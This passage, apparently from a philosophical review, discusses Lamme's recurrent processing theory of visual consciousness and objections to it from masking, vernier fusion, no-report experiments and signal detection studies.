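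Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017), who also used Kanizsa figures, made the most direct comparison of masking and inattention. They trained a computer program to detect from electrical brain activity whether the illusory shape was present. Masking made people worse at reporting the shape and the program worse at detecting it, although signals from the feedforward sweep remained. The attentional blink also made people worse at reporting the shape, but the program could still detect it. The brain had therefore organised the image even when people could not say what was in it. This supports the distinction between Stages 2 and 3 better than the earlier experiments do. It does not show that people experienced the shape during the blink, because unconscious processing might organise images too.

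### Is recurrence alone enough?

When *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* appeared, several commentators questioned the inference from Stage 4 to Stage 3. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan pointed out that widespread recurrence also separates Stage 4 from Stages 1 and 2. Stage 2 shows at most that reaching frontal areas is not enough for experience without recurrence. Experience might still require both recurrence and frontal involvement, in which case Stage 3 would be unconscious.

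Lamme thinks Stage 3 already has the important properties of conscious vision, such as organised objects, and lacks only access and report. In his view, going from Stage 2 to Stage 3 changes the kind of processing, while going from Stage 3 to Stage 4 extends the same kind to more areas. His conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis, but global workspace theorists think the spread to more areas is what makes a content conscious, so they need not accept that it is a minor difference. To settle the matter, Lamme needs a reason beyond the four stages to prefer the simpler condition, that local feedback is enough.

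Anil Seth and Adam Barrett objected that recurrence persists in unconscious states. The 1998 recordings are a partial answer, because at least one recurrent signal disappeared under anaesthesia. Defenders also say that local recurrence is sufficient only under certain background conditions, such as working connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. That is reasonable, since nobody expects isolated visual tissue to see anything, but the theory is less precise until someone specifies those conditions.

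A change in visual activity that looks like a sign of consciousness can occur without it. When the two eyes receive conflicting images, cells that respond to one image become less active, and researchers once linked such changes in early visual areas directly to conscious perception. But *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* recently reported that this suppression remained strong in 127 cells from five anaesthetised mice. The experiment did not measure recurrence, so it doesn't refute Lamme.

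Tsuchiya and van Boxtel argued that recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. Kozuch has since examined evidence on both points, including evidence from people with damage to V1, which seems to be part of most recurrent loops in vision. In Riddoch syndrome, such patients can still experience fast movement in the blind part of their visual field, though without shape or colour. One patient, known as GY, saw a moving flash there when researchers stimulated V5 on both sides of the brain, but not when they stimulated only the damaged side. Kozuch infers that V5 on the healthy side took the place of V1 in a recurrent loop. He therefore still holds that experience requires recurrence, but not that V1 must take part. He proposes testing whether, when a pulse to V1 stops a healthy person from seeing a moving flash, stimulating V5 on the opposite side brings the flash back.

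Kozuch defends the claim that local feedback is enough for experience against brain-imaging studies in which visual areas respond to images that people do not see. He argues that in many cases the response was weak enough to suggest that recurrent loops never formed. In binocular rivalry, for instance, each eye receives a different pattern but people see only one at a time, and the suppressed pattern produced about 10% as much activity as the visible one. In other studies, a moving background made a target vanish from view and activity in visual areas rose. Kozuch attributes the rise to competition between cells, or to the brain filling in the background where the target had been. This is a fair defence, but lower activity is only indirect evidence that recurrence was absent.

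Kozuch's defence also fits awkwardly with Lamme's argument. Kozuch treats the target that people miss in an attentional blink as unconscious, and suggests that recurrent loops formed only on the trials when they saw it. But Lamme classes the missed target as Stage 3, and the results of Fahrenfort and colleagues suggest that the brain still organises it. Kozuch's defence keeps the theory close to what people report, but it loses one of the main examples of experience without access.

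Ibáñez and Bekinschtein responded to the argument from binding by pointing out that artificial networks can organise images too. Few people in this debate would conclude that such networks have visual experiences. Lamme could limit his claim to brains like ours, where recurrence might still be what makes vision conscious. But the objection shows that organising an image is different from experiencing it, so explaining how an image is organised does not automatically explain how it is experienced.

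### Features that stay unseen for almost half a second

Michel and Doerig present a harder problem for the theory. If a red disc appears for 20 milliseconds and a green disc replaces it for another 20, people see one yellow disc. The brain must keep information about the red disc until the green one arrives, yet people see neither red nor green. Lamme can explain this because the two signals could merge before recurrent processing begins.

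He cannot give the same explanation when the merging takes much longer. A vernier is a pair of vertical bars, one above the other, with a small sideways shift between them. When Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) showed two verniers with opposite shifts in quick succession, people saw a single, nearly straight one. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head could still change its apparent shift up to 370 milliseconds after the first vernier appeared. Early pulses made the second vernier dominate, and later ones made the first dominate.

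Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) found a similar effect without magnetic pulses. They showed a rapid series of vertical lines that seemed to spread outwards from the centre of the screen. When the first line was a vernier, people saw its shift carried along the moving stream and could name its direction about 75% of the time. When a vernier with the opposite shift appeared later in the stream, the two shifts cancelled out and performance fell to chance. The shifts cancelled out at delays of up to 290 milliseconds for everyone and up to 450 for half of the observers. People could not report the verniers separately even when the experimenters told them where each would appear and asked them to try.

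Michel and Doerig argue that recurrent processing of the first vernier must have begun before the second arrived. People see the first vernier easily when only straight lines follow, and the brain cannot know 400 milliseconds in advance that an opposite vernier is coming. If people's reports are accurate, recurrent processing occurred without experience of the first vernier.

Lamme could reply that people briefly experienced the first vernier before the combined image replaced it. But this would be very different from saying that a person experiences more letters than she can name, because these people were attending to the right place, had little to remember and answered at once. It would also conflict with Lamme's 2004 definition of unconscious stimuli as "those that we cannot report about, even when attended to".

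The reply would also weaken the evidence for recurrence. Lamme has argued that people do not see masked images, because an attentive person who is ready to respond has no reason not to report them. The same is true of the verniers, so if people can experience those without being able to report them, they could also experience masked images this way. Semir Zeki, who thinks that representing a feature in a visual area is enough to make it conscious, could then say that they do. Lamme would lose one of his main reasons for linking experience to recurrence. This seems to be the strongest objection to his theory, because it relies on the standard he uses to support it.

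Kozuch replies that the brain never forms a stable representation of either vernier before the two merge. Conflicting shapes in nearly the same place make groups of cells compete and suppress each other. Scharnowski and colleagues preferred an explanation of this kind. Kozuch therefore adds a condition to the theory, so that a simple visual content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it "stably and actionably". A representation is actionable if other parts of the cognitive system can use it as a sign that something is present, and stable if it remains usable despite interference. Kozuch suggests that synchronised activity might be a sign of stability. If researchers found such activity while people were still unaware of the first vernier, that would count against his proposal.

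The revision answers the objection but requires two concessions. First, a later vernier can still change what people see after 450 milliseconds, so a stable representation may sometimes take that long to form. Experience would then begin much later than the 100 to 150 milliseconds usually given for recurrent processing. Second, being usable by the rest of the cognitive system is close to access consciousness. Kozuch's condition requires only that other systems could use the information, so it still allows experiences that a person does not actually access, but it leaves little room for experiences that she could not access.

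The same results are a problem for global workspace theory, which usually puts broadcasting at about 300 milliseconds. Its defenders would have to explain why a vernier can still change what people see after that.

### Are frontal areas necessary?

If local recurrence is enough, people should be able to see without the frontal areas that support access. Kozuch points out that damage to the prefrontal cortex often does not cause the loss of visual experience that rival theories predict, though others, including Michel, dispute this evidence. In a more extreme experiment that Block describes, Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal, parietal and some temporal areas from one side of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the other side. The monkeys stopped responding to visual stimuli, at least for a time, although their visual areas were intact. But if the emotional system on the damaged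 side remained, they moved their eyes and heads as if looking around, whereas monkeys without V1 stared fixedly. The monkeys that seemed to look around may have had visual experiences they could not act on, or they may have moved this way without visual experience.

The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested the role of frontal areas in experience in 256 people, using brain imaging and magnetic and electrical recordings. Supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory had agreed on predictions beforehand. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how a system's parts work together as a whole. The experiment did not test Lamme's theory directly. Frontal areas carried information about some of what people saw, such as the category of an image, but little about some other visible features. They also mostly lacked the burst of activity that global workspace theory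 predicted when an image disappeared. Activity in some visual areas lasted as long as the image did.

These results make it less likely that frontal areas hold all the detail of visual experience. They do not show that vision can be conscious without any frontal involvement, because frontal areas did carry some information and briefly synchronised with early visual areas. The consortium also did not find the lasting synchrony among visual areas that integrated information theory predicted. Lamme's theory does not require that pattern, but without it his supporters lack a clear sign that visual areas keep exchanging signals while a person looks at an image.

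## Can experience be studied apart from report and cognition?

Almost every experiment in this dispute classifies images as seen or unseen by what a subject does, such as speaking, pressing a button or moving her eyes. But the same behaviour shows that she has access to the image. Block calls the resulting difficulty "the methodological puzzle of consciousness research". Researchers start from clear cases of conscious vision and look for what these cases share in the brain. In all of them people can report what they see, so the machinery for reporting is active along with whatever produces experience. To decide whether that machinery is part of the basis of experience, researchers need to know whether unreportable contents are ever conscious. But they cannot find that out without first deciding whether experience requires the machinery.

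### Which behaviour counts?

Lamme argued in 2006 that behaviour cannot resolve this circularity, because researchers do not agree on which behaviour shows experience. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. Usually only the left half can speak, and it receives only the right side of the visual field. When an object appears on the left, the patient says she sees nothing. Yet her left hand, which the right half controls, can draw the object or pick it out from a row. Her speech and her drawing lead to opposite conclusions about whether she saw the object, and nothing in the experiment favours one test over the other.

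Researchers also treat the same behaviour differently in different patients. People with blindsight can point to objects they deny seeing, and people with visual agnosia can correctly pick up objects they fail to recognise. Researchers count both abilities as unconscious. Patients with neglect, usually after damage to the parietal cortex, ignore objects on one side, and researchers take their failure to look at or handle these objects as a sign that they are not conscious of them. These judgements affect theories of consciousness, since agnosia then seems to place it in the visual areas and neglect in a frontal and parietal network. The two judgements can both be right, because consciousness could normally lead people to handle objects even if other processes can too. But they show how much experimenters have to assume before they can draw conclusions about consciousness.

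Lamme proposes giving neural and behavioural evidence equal weight. He accepts reports in the clear cases, when people say they see a plainly visible object or when patients with blindsight say they see nothing. He thinks brain evidence should help decide the disputed cases in between, such as inattentional blindness. Dehaene and colleagues had written that science did not seem able to address whether people experience anything in such "preconscious" states. Lamme thinks it seems that way only because researchers let behavioural evidence override all other evidence. He points out that science often corrects everyday categories, as when biologists classed dolphins as mammals. He argues that researchers should judge neural definitions of experience by how well they explain all the evidence, and he does not insist that his own is correct.

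Lamme chose recurrent processing partly because it may be necessary for learning. Connections between nerve cells tend to strengthen when the sending and receiving cells are active together. Recurrent processing keeps both active, whereas Lamme thinks the feedforward sweep leaves no lasting trace. He concluded that "we need consciousness to learn". He also predicted that learning would depend on how a stimulus looks, such as its colour, rather than on its physical properties, such as its wavelength, even when people cannot report what they learned.

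Wiens (2008), in *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, describes an experiment in which Breitmeyer, Ro and Singhal showed people blue, green and white discs, masked by blue or green rings so that people could not tell the discs apart. After a white disc, people named the colour of a green ring faster than that of a blue one. Yet when they guessed the disc's colour, they mistook white for blue more often than for green. The white was physically closer to the green, so the masked disc seems to have affected responses through its physical properties rather than its appearance. This fits Lamme's view that masked colours are unconscious. A more informative test would use unmasked colours that people ignore, because his theory predicts that their effects should follow appearance. Even if they did, a critic could say that the brain had worked out the apparent colour unconsciously.

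Lamme separates experience from attention, working memory, language and report. If experience were no different from those functions, he argues, researchers might as well study them and drop the word "consciousness". But he still ties experience to perceptual organisation and learning, which are also functions. His view is therefore narrower than the claim that experience has no function, though his critics sometimes confuse the two.

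Morten Overgaard, who works on how to measure consciousness, objected that researchers have to validate any neural marker by introspection. They link recurrent processing to experience only because people report seeing the images that produce it, so he argued that the marker should not be able to overrule people's reports. Lamme's 2006 argument contains the reply that researchers can use reports in clear cases to establish a marker, then apply it to unclear ones. In the same way, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and later used them to correct those sensations. But thermometers also agreed with one another and with regularities such as melting points. Lamme has comparable evidence that recurrence goes with organisation and learning, but this doesn't establish whether it goes with experience when people report none, which is the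 question the marker was supposed to answer.

### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, argued that no experiment could test a theory like Lamme's. They imagined a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons isolate the colour areas of a patient's brain. These areas receive their normal input and respond to it exactly as before, but they can no longer send signals to the areas for attention, decisions and speech. The rest of her visual system works normally, so she recognises a red apple as an apple but says it has no colour. She knows that according to some theories she is experiencing red, so she concentrates on the apple, but she still finds no colour. If red used to excite her, it no longer does, because excitement would mean that information about the colour had reached the rest of her mind.

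Everything Lamme's theory requires for an experience of red is still there, so he would apparently have to say that she has one. Cohen and Dennett reply that if her denial does not count against the theory, nothing could. They make the same objection to Zeki and to a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. They also quote Lamme's own remark that people cannot know whether they have an experience without using functions such as attention, memory or inner speech. They ask what reason there is, in that case, to call local recurrence conscious.

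Cohen and Dennett considered whether the colour area might have an experience of its own, as some people think the right half of a split brain does. Connecting the area to a loudspeaker would produce no reports, because the area lacks the functions needed to choose and describe a thought. Connecting it to a system with those functions would probably produce reports of colour. They think this second connection would make the colour information conscious. Lamme would also expect these reports, because on his view the connection would give access to an experience that was already there.

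Johannes Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012). The title gives their main disagreement with Cohen and Dennett, who want a science of consciousness to explain how functions such as attention and memory combine to produce it. The demand to explain phenomenology is fair, because someone could explain how a patient detects, remembers and names red without explaining why red looks the way it does. But it applies to Lamme too, who admitted in 2006 that his definition does not by itself explain why recurrent processing feels like anything.

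Cohen and Dennett's rejoinder, *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme* (2012), discussed how to define reportability, accessibility and sufficiency. The definitions matter because Cohen and Dennett never claimed that consciousness requires behaviour. In their first paper they described a patient who is completely paralysed, even in the eyes. She can still attend to what she hears and store some of it in memory, so on their view she is conscious although she can report nothing. Their disagreement with Lamme is therefore about whether she could be conscious of something she had neither attended to nor stored in memory.

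Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, thinks that Cohen and Dennett show less than they claim. On what he calls the "access hypothesis", a state is conscious only if its content is directly available, without further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reporting and reasoning. Someone could reject this hypothesis and still link experience to function. An emotional reaction to red, for example, would be a function but not cognitive access. The content of an experience might also be available only indirectly, after attention selects it. At best, then, the perfect experiment counts only against experience that has no function at all. Phillips adds that it is just as unclear how anyone could confirm that experience does require access.

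The perfect experiment also reveals a tension in Lamme's position. He believes blindsight patients who say they see nothing, because nothing restores normal sight in the blind field and what they fail to see never prompts them to act spontaneously. Both reasons apply equally to the patient with the isolated colour areas, so by this standard she does not experience red. But if consciousness is recurrent processing, she does. Kozuch's version of the theory avoids the conflict by requiring that other systems be able to use the content, which implies that she sees no colour.

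Murray Shanahan used the example of a painkiller to question Lamme about such cases. One way to set up the example is to compare two drugs. The first stops recurrent processing in the areas that register pain. The second leaves that processing intact but keeps it from spreading to the areas for attention, memory and action. Patients on either drug lie still during an operation, say they feel nothing and remember no pain. If Lamme's account of vision also applies to pain, the second drug leaves patients in pain that they cannot notice, so he has a reason to prefer the first. Cohen and Dennett have no such reason, because neither group of patients is bothered by anything. By the reasoning in Lamme's 2006 paper, the patients' denial would not settle whether they were in pain, since the drug might have removed only their ability to report it.

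That answer is consistent, and it explains why someone might care about experience without access. But it is harder to accept for pain than for vision. Unnoticed colour could still be organised into objects, so it makes some sense to say that it is seen. It is less clear what remains of pain when it does not distress the patient or make her want it to stop. Someone who thinks the distress is itself a local process could still agree with Lamme, but would need to show separately that it is local.

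### Experiments without reports

Some researchers try to avoid the puzzle by not asking people to report. Frässle and colleagues did this with binocular rivalry, in which people see first one eye's image and then the other's. They inferred which image a person was seeing from small tracking movements of the eyes and changes in pupil size. Frontal areas were more active than in a comparison condition when people reported each switch, but when people only watched, the difference was mostly limited to areas further back. This might suggest that frontal areas are needed for reporting but not for seeing.

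Phillips gives two reasons to resist this conclusion. The first is that the experiment tested what causes the switches. In the comparison condition, a "replay", the image on the screen actually changed, to imitate the switches people experience in rivalry. The experimenters subtracted brain activity during the replay from activity during rivalry. But people consciously see the changes in both conditions. Suppose a frontal area has to reach an activity level of 5 for someone to see any change. It will reach 5 in both conditions, so the subtraction will give zero. The result can therefore show that frontal areas do not start the switches, but not that people can see without them.

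His second reason is that some brain activity might be necessary for experience without varying with its content. The lamp in a film projector stays the same from scene to scene, but without it there is no picture. Frontal activity could play a similar role, and an experiment that looks only for differences between percepts would miss it. Also, a person who gives no report may still notice and think about what she sees, so removing the report does not remove access.

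Later results do not clearly favour either side. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, report that most experiments of this kind find much less frontal activity when people need not report, but that parts of the frontal cortex usually remain linked to conscious vision. This is a problem both for the claim that consciousness requires activity across the whole brain and for the claim that visual areas are enough. But Phillips's argument applies here too, since the remaining frontal activity could be a result of seeing something rather than part of it. For example, a switch may draw attention even when nobody asks about it.

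The puzzle also affects evidence against Lamme. Sergent and colleagues found that a cue up to 400 milliseconds after an image made people less likely to say they had seen nothing. They concluded that the cue had made the image conscious after it had disappeared, which is how Phillips had earlier suggested Sperling's tones might work. But Phillips also points out that the image may have been conscious from the start, and the cue may only have kept it from being forgotten. When Ward and colleagues secretly rearranged the colours of uncued letters, people did not notice, although they could still judge how varied the colours were. Ward and colleagues took this as a sign that experience is sparse, but people would also have missed the change if they had experienced each colour without storing it in working memory.

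The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a solution that resembles Lamme's comparison with dolphins. Researchers would begin with a large sample of states that people report, and look for neural and behavioural signs that tend to occur together. A single cluster of signs would support the view that experience requires access. If there were two clusters, one might indicate experience and the other access, and researchers could then look for cases where the first occurred without the second.

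Phillips doubts that two clusters would settle the question. A global workspace theorist distinguishes preconscious states from conscious ones, so she could call the first cluster preconscious and identify the second with both experience and access. Shea replies that the word "consciousness" refers to whatever explains the successful predictions people make with it, but both clusters would explain some of these predictions. Phillips concludes that nobody yet knows how to find out whether consciousness requires cognition, though he does not rule out finding a way. His conclusion seems right about the evidence so far. It also shows that Lamme's equal weighting needs a rule for deciding which neural differences matter to experience.

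### What does it mean when people say they saw nothing?

Another approach is to look more closely at people's denials. Wiens explains why these are hard to interpret. One person may say she saw a face when she made out two eyes, while another says so only if she saw every feature clearly. They could have the same experience and give different answers. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people can tell whether something was there from how willing they are to say yes. It measures the first with a quantity called d′:

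d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of cases a person detects, and the false alarm rate is how often she says yes when there is nothing to detect. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose a cautious person says yes on 50% of trials with a face and 10% of trials without one. Her d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. A bolder person with rates of 80% and 33% has almost the same score, 0.84 − (−0.44) = 1.28. The cautious person denies seeing half of the faces, but she can detect them about as well as the bolder person can.

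Nartker and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to inattentional blindness. They asked people whether they had noticed an unexpected object, then had them answer questions about it, guessing if necessary. They also tested people who had been shown no unexpected object, to see how readily people say yes. As a group, people were reluctant to say they had noticed something, and those who said they had not could still do better than chance on questions about features such as the object's location and colour. This weakens the assumption that people who report noticing nothing in these experiments see nothing. But it does not establish experience without access, since people used the information to answer. They may have had a faint experience they hesitated to report, or guessed from unconscious information, as in blindsight.

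Confidence and clarity ratings are open to similar doubts. In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) respond to an experiment in which Fahrenfort and colleagues punished people with sounds or loss of money. The punishments changed the standards people used to rate how clearly they perceived something, and Fahrenfort's team concluded that such ratings do not reliably measure experience. If they are right, Overgaard's demand that researchers validate brain measures against introspection becomes harder to meet, but the same doubts apply to the reports Lamme needs for his clear cases.

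Amir, Assaf, Yovel and Mudrik (2023) tried to produce more direct evidence of experience without access, in a situation like that of the refrigerator hum. People in their experiments lacked access to a stimulus while it was present, but could afterwards judge what it had been like. The experimenters argued that neither unconscious processing nor a reaction to the end of the stimulus could fully explain this. The result is better evidence than a simple failure to report, because people later say that they had the experience. But they make that judgement after gaining access, so the brain may have stored the stimulus unconsciously and produced a conscious memory of it only when they were asked.

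In a later paper that favours the second reading, Mudrik and colleagues argue that phenomenal and access consciousness are two conditions that every conscious state must meet, rather than two types of consciousness. The brain must organise a content in a way that could feel like something, and other systems must have access to it. They argue that access alone is not enough either, giving the example of an AI system that has access to its internal states without experiencing anything. On this view, unaccessed contents are unconscious, though they can become conscious later. Recurrent processing could still explain the first condition.

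They also distinguish access from report. Someone may have access to more of a scene than she can remember or put into words, so experience can overflow report but not access. This distinction lets them take seriously people's claim to have seen a rich display. But it does not solve Block's puzzle, because their definition of consciousness rules out experience without access, and the experiments they cite in support are open to Phillips's objections.

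Their disagreement with Lamme may also be smaller than it appears. They require only that a content can have a minimal influence on thought or behaviour, and they leave open what the minimal form of access is. Ignored images can speed up later responses and may support learning. If such effects counted as access, many of Lamme's examples would meet both conditions. If access requires that a person be able to use the content flexibly, as in Block's original definition, the same examples would be unconscious.
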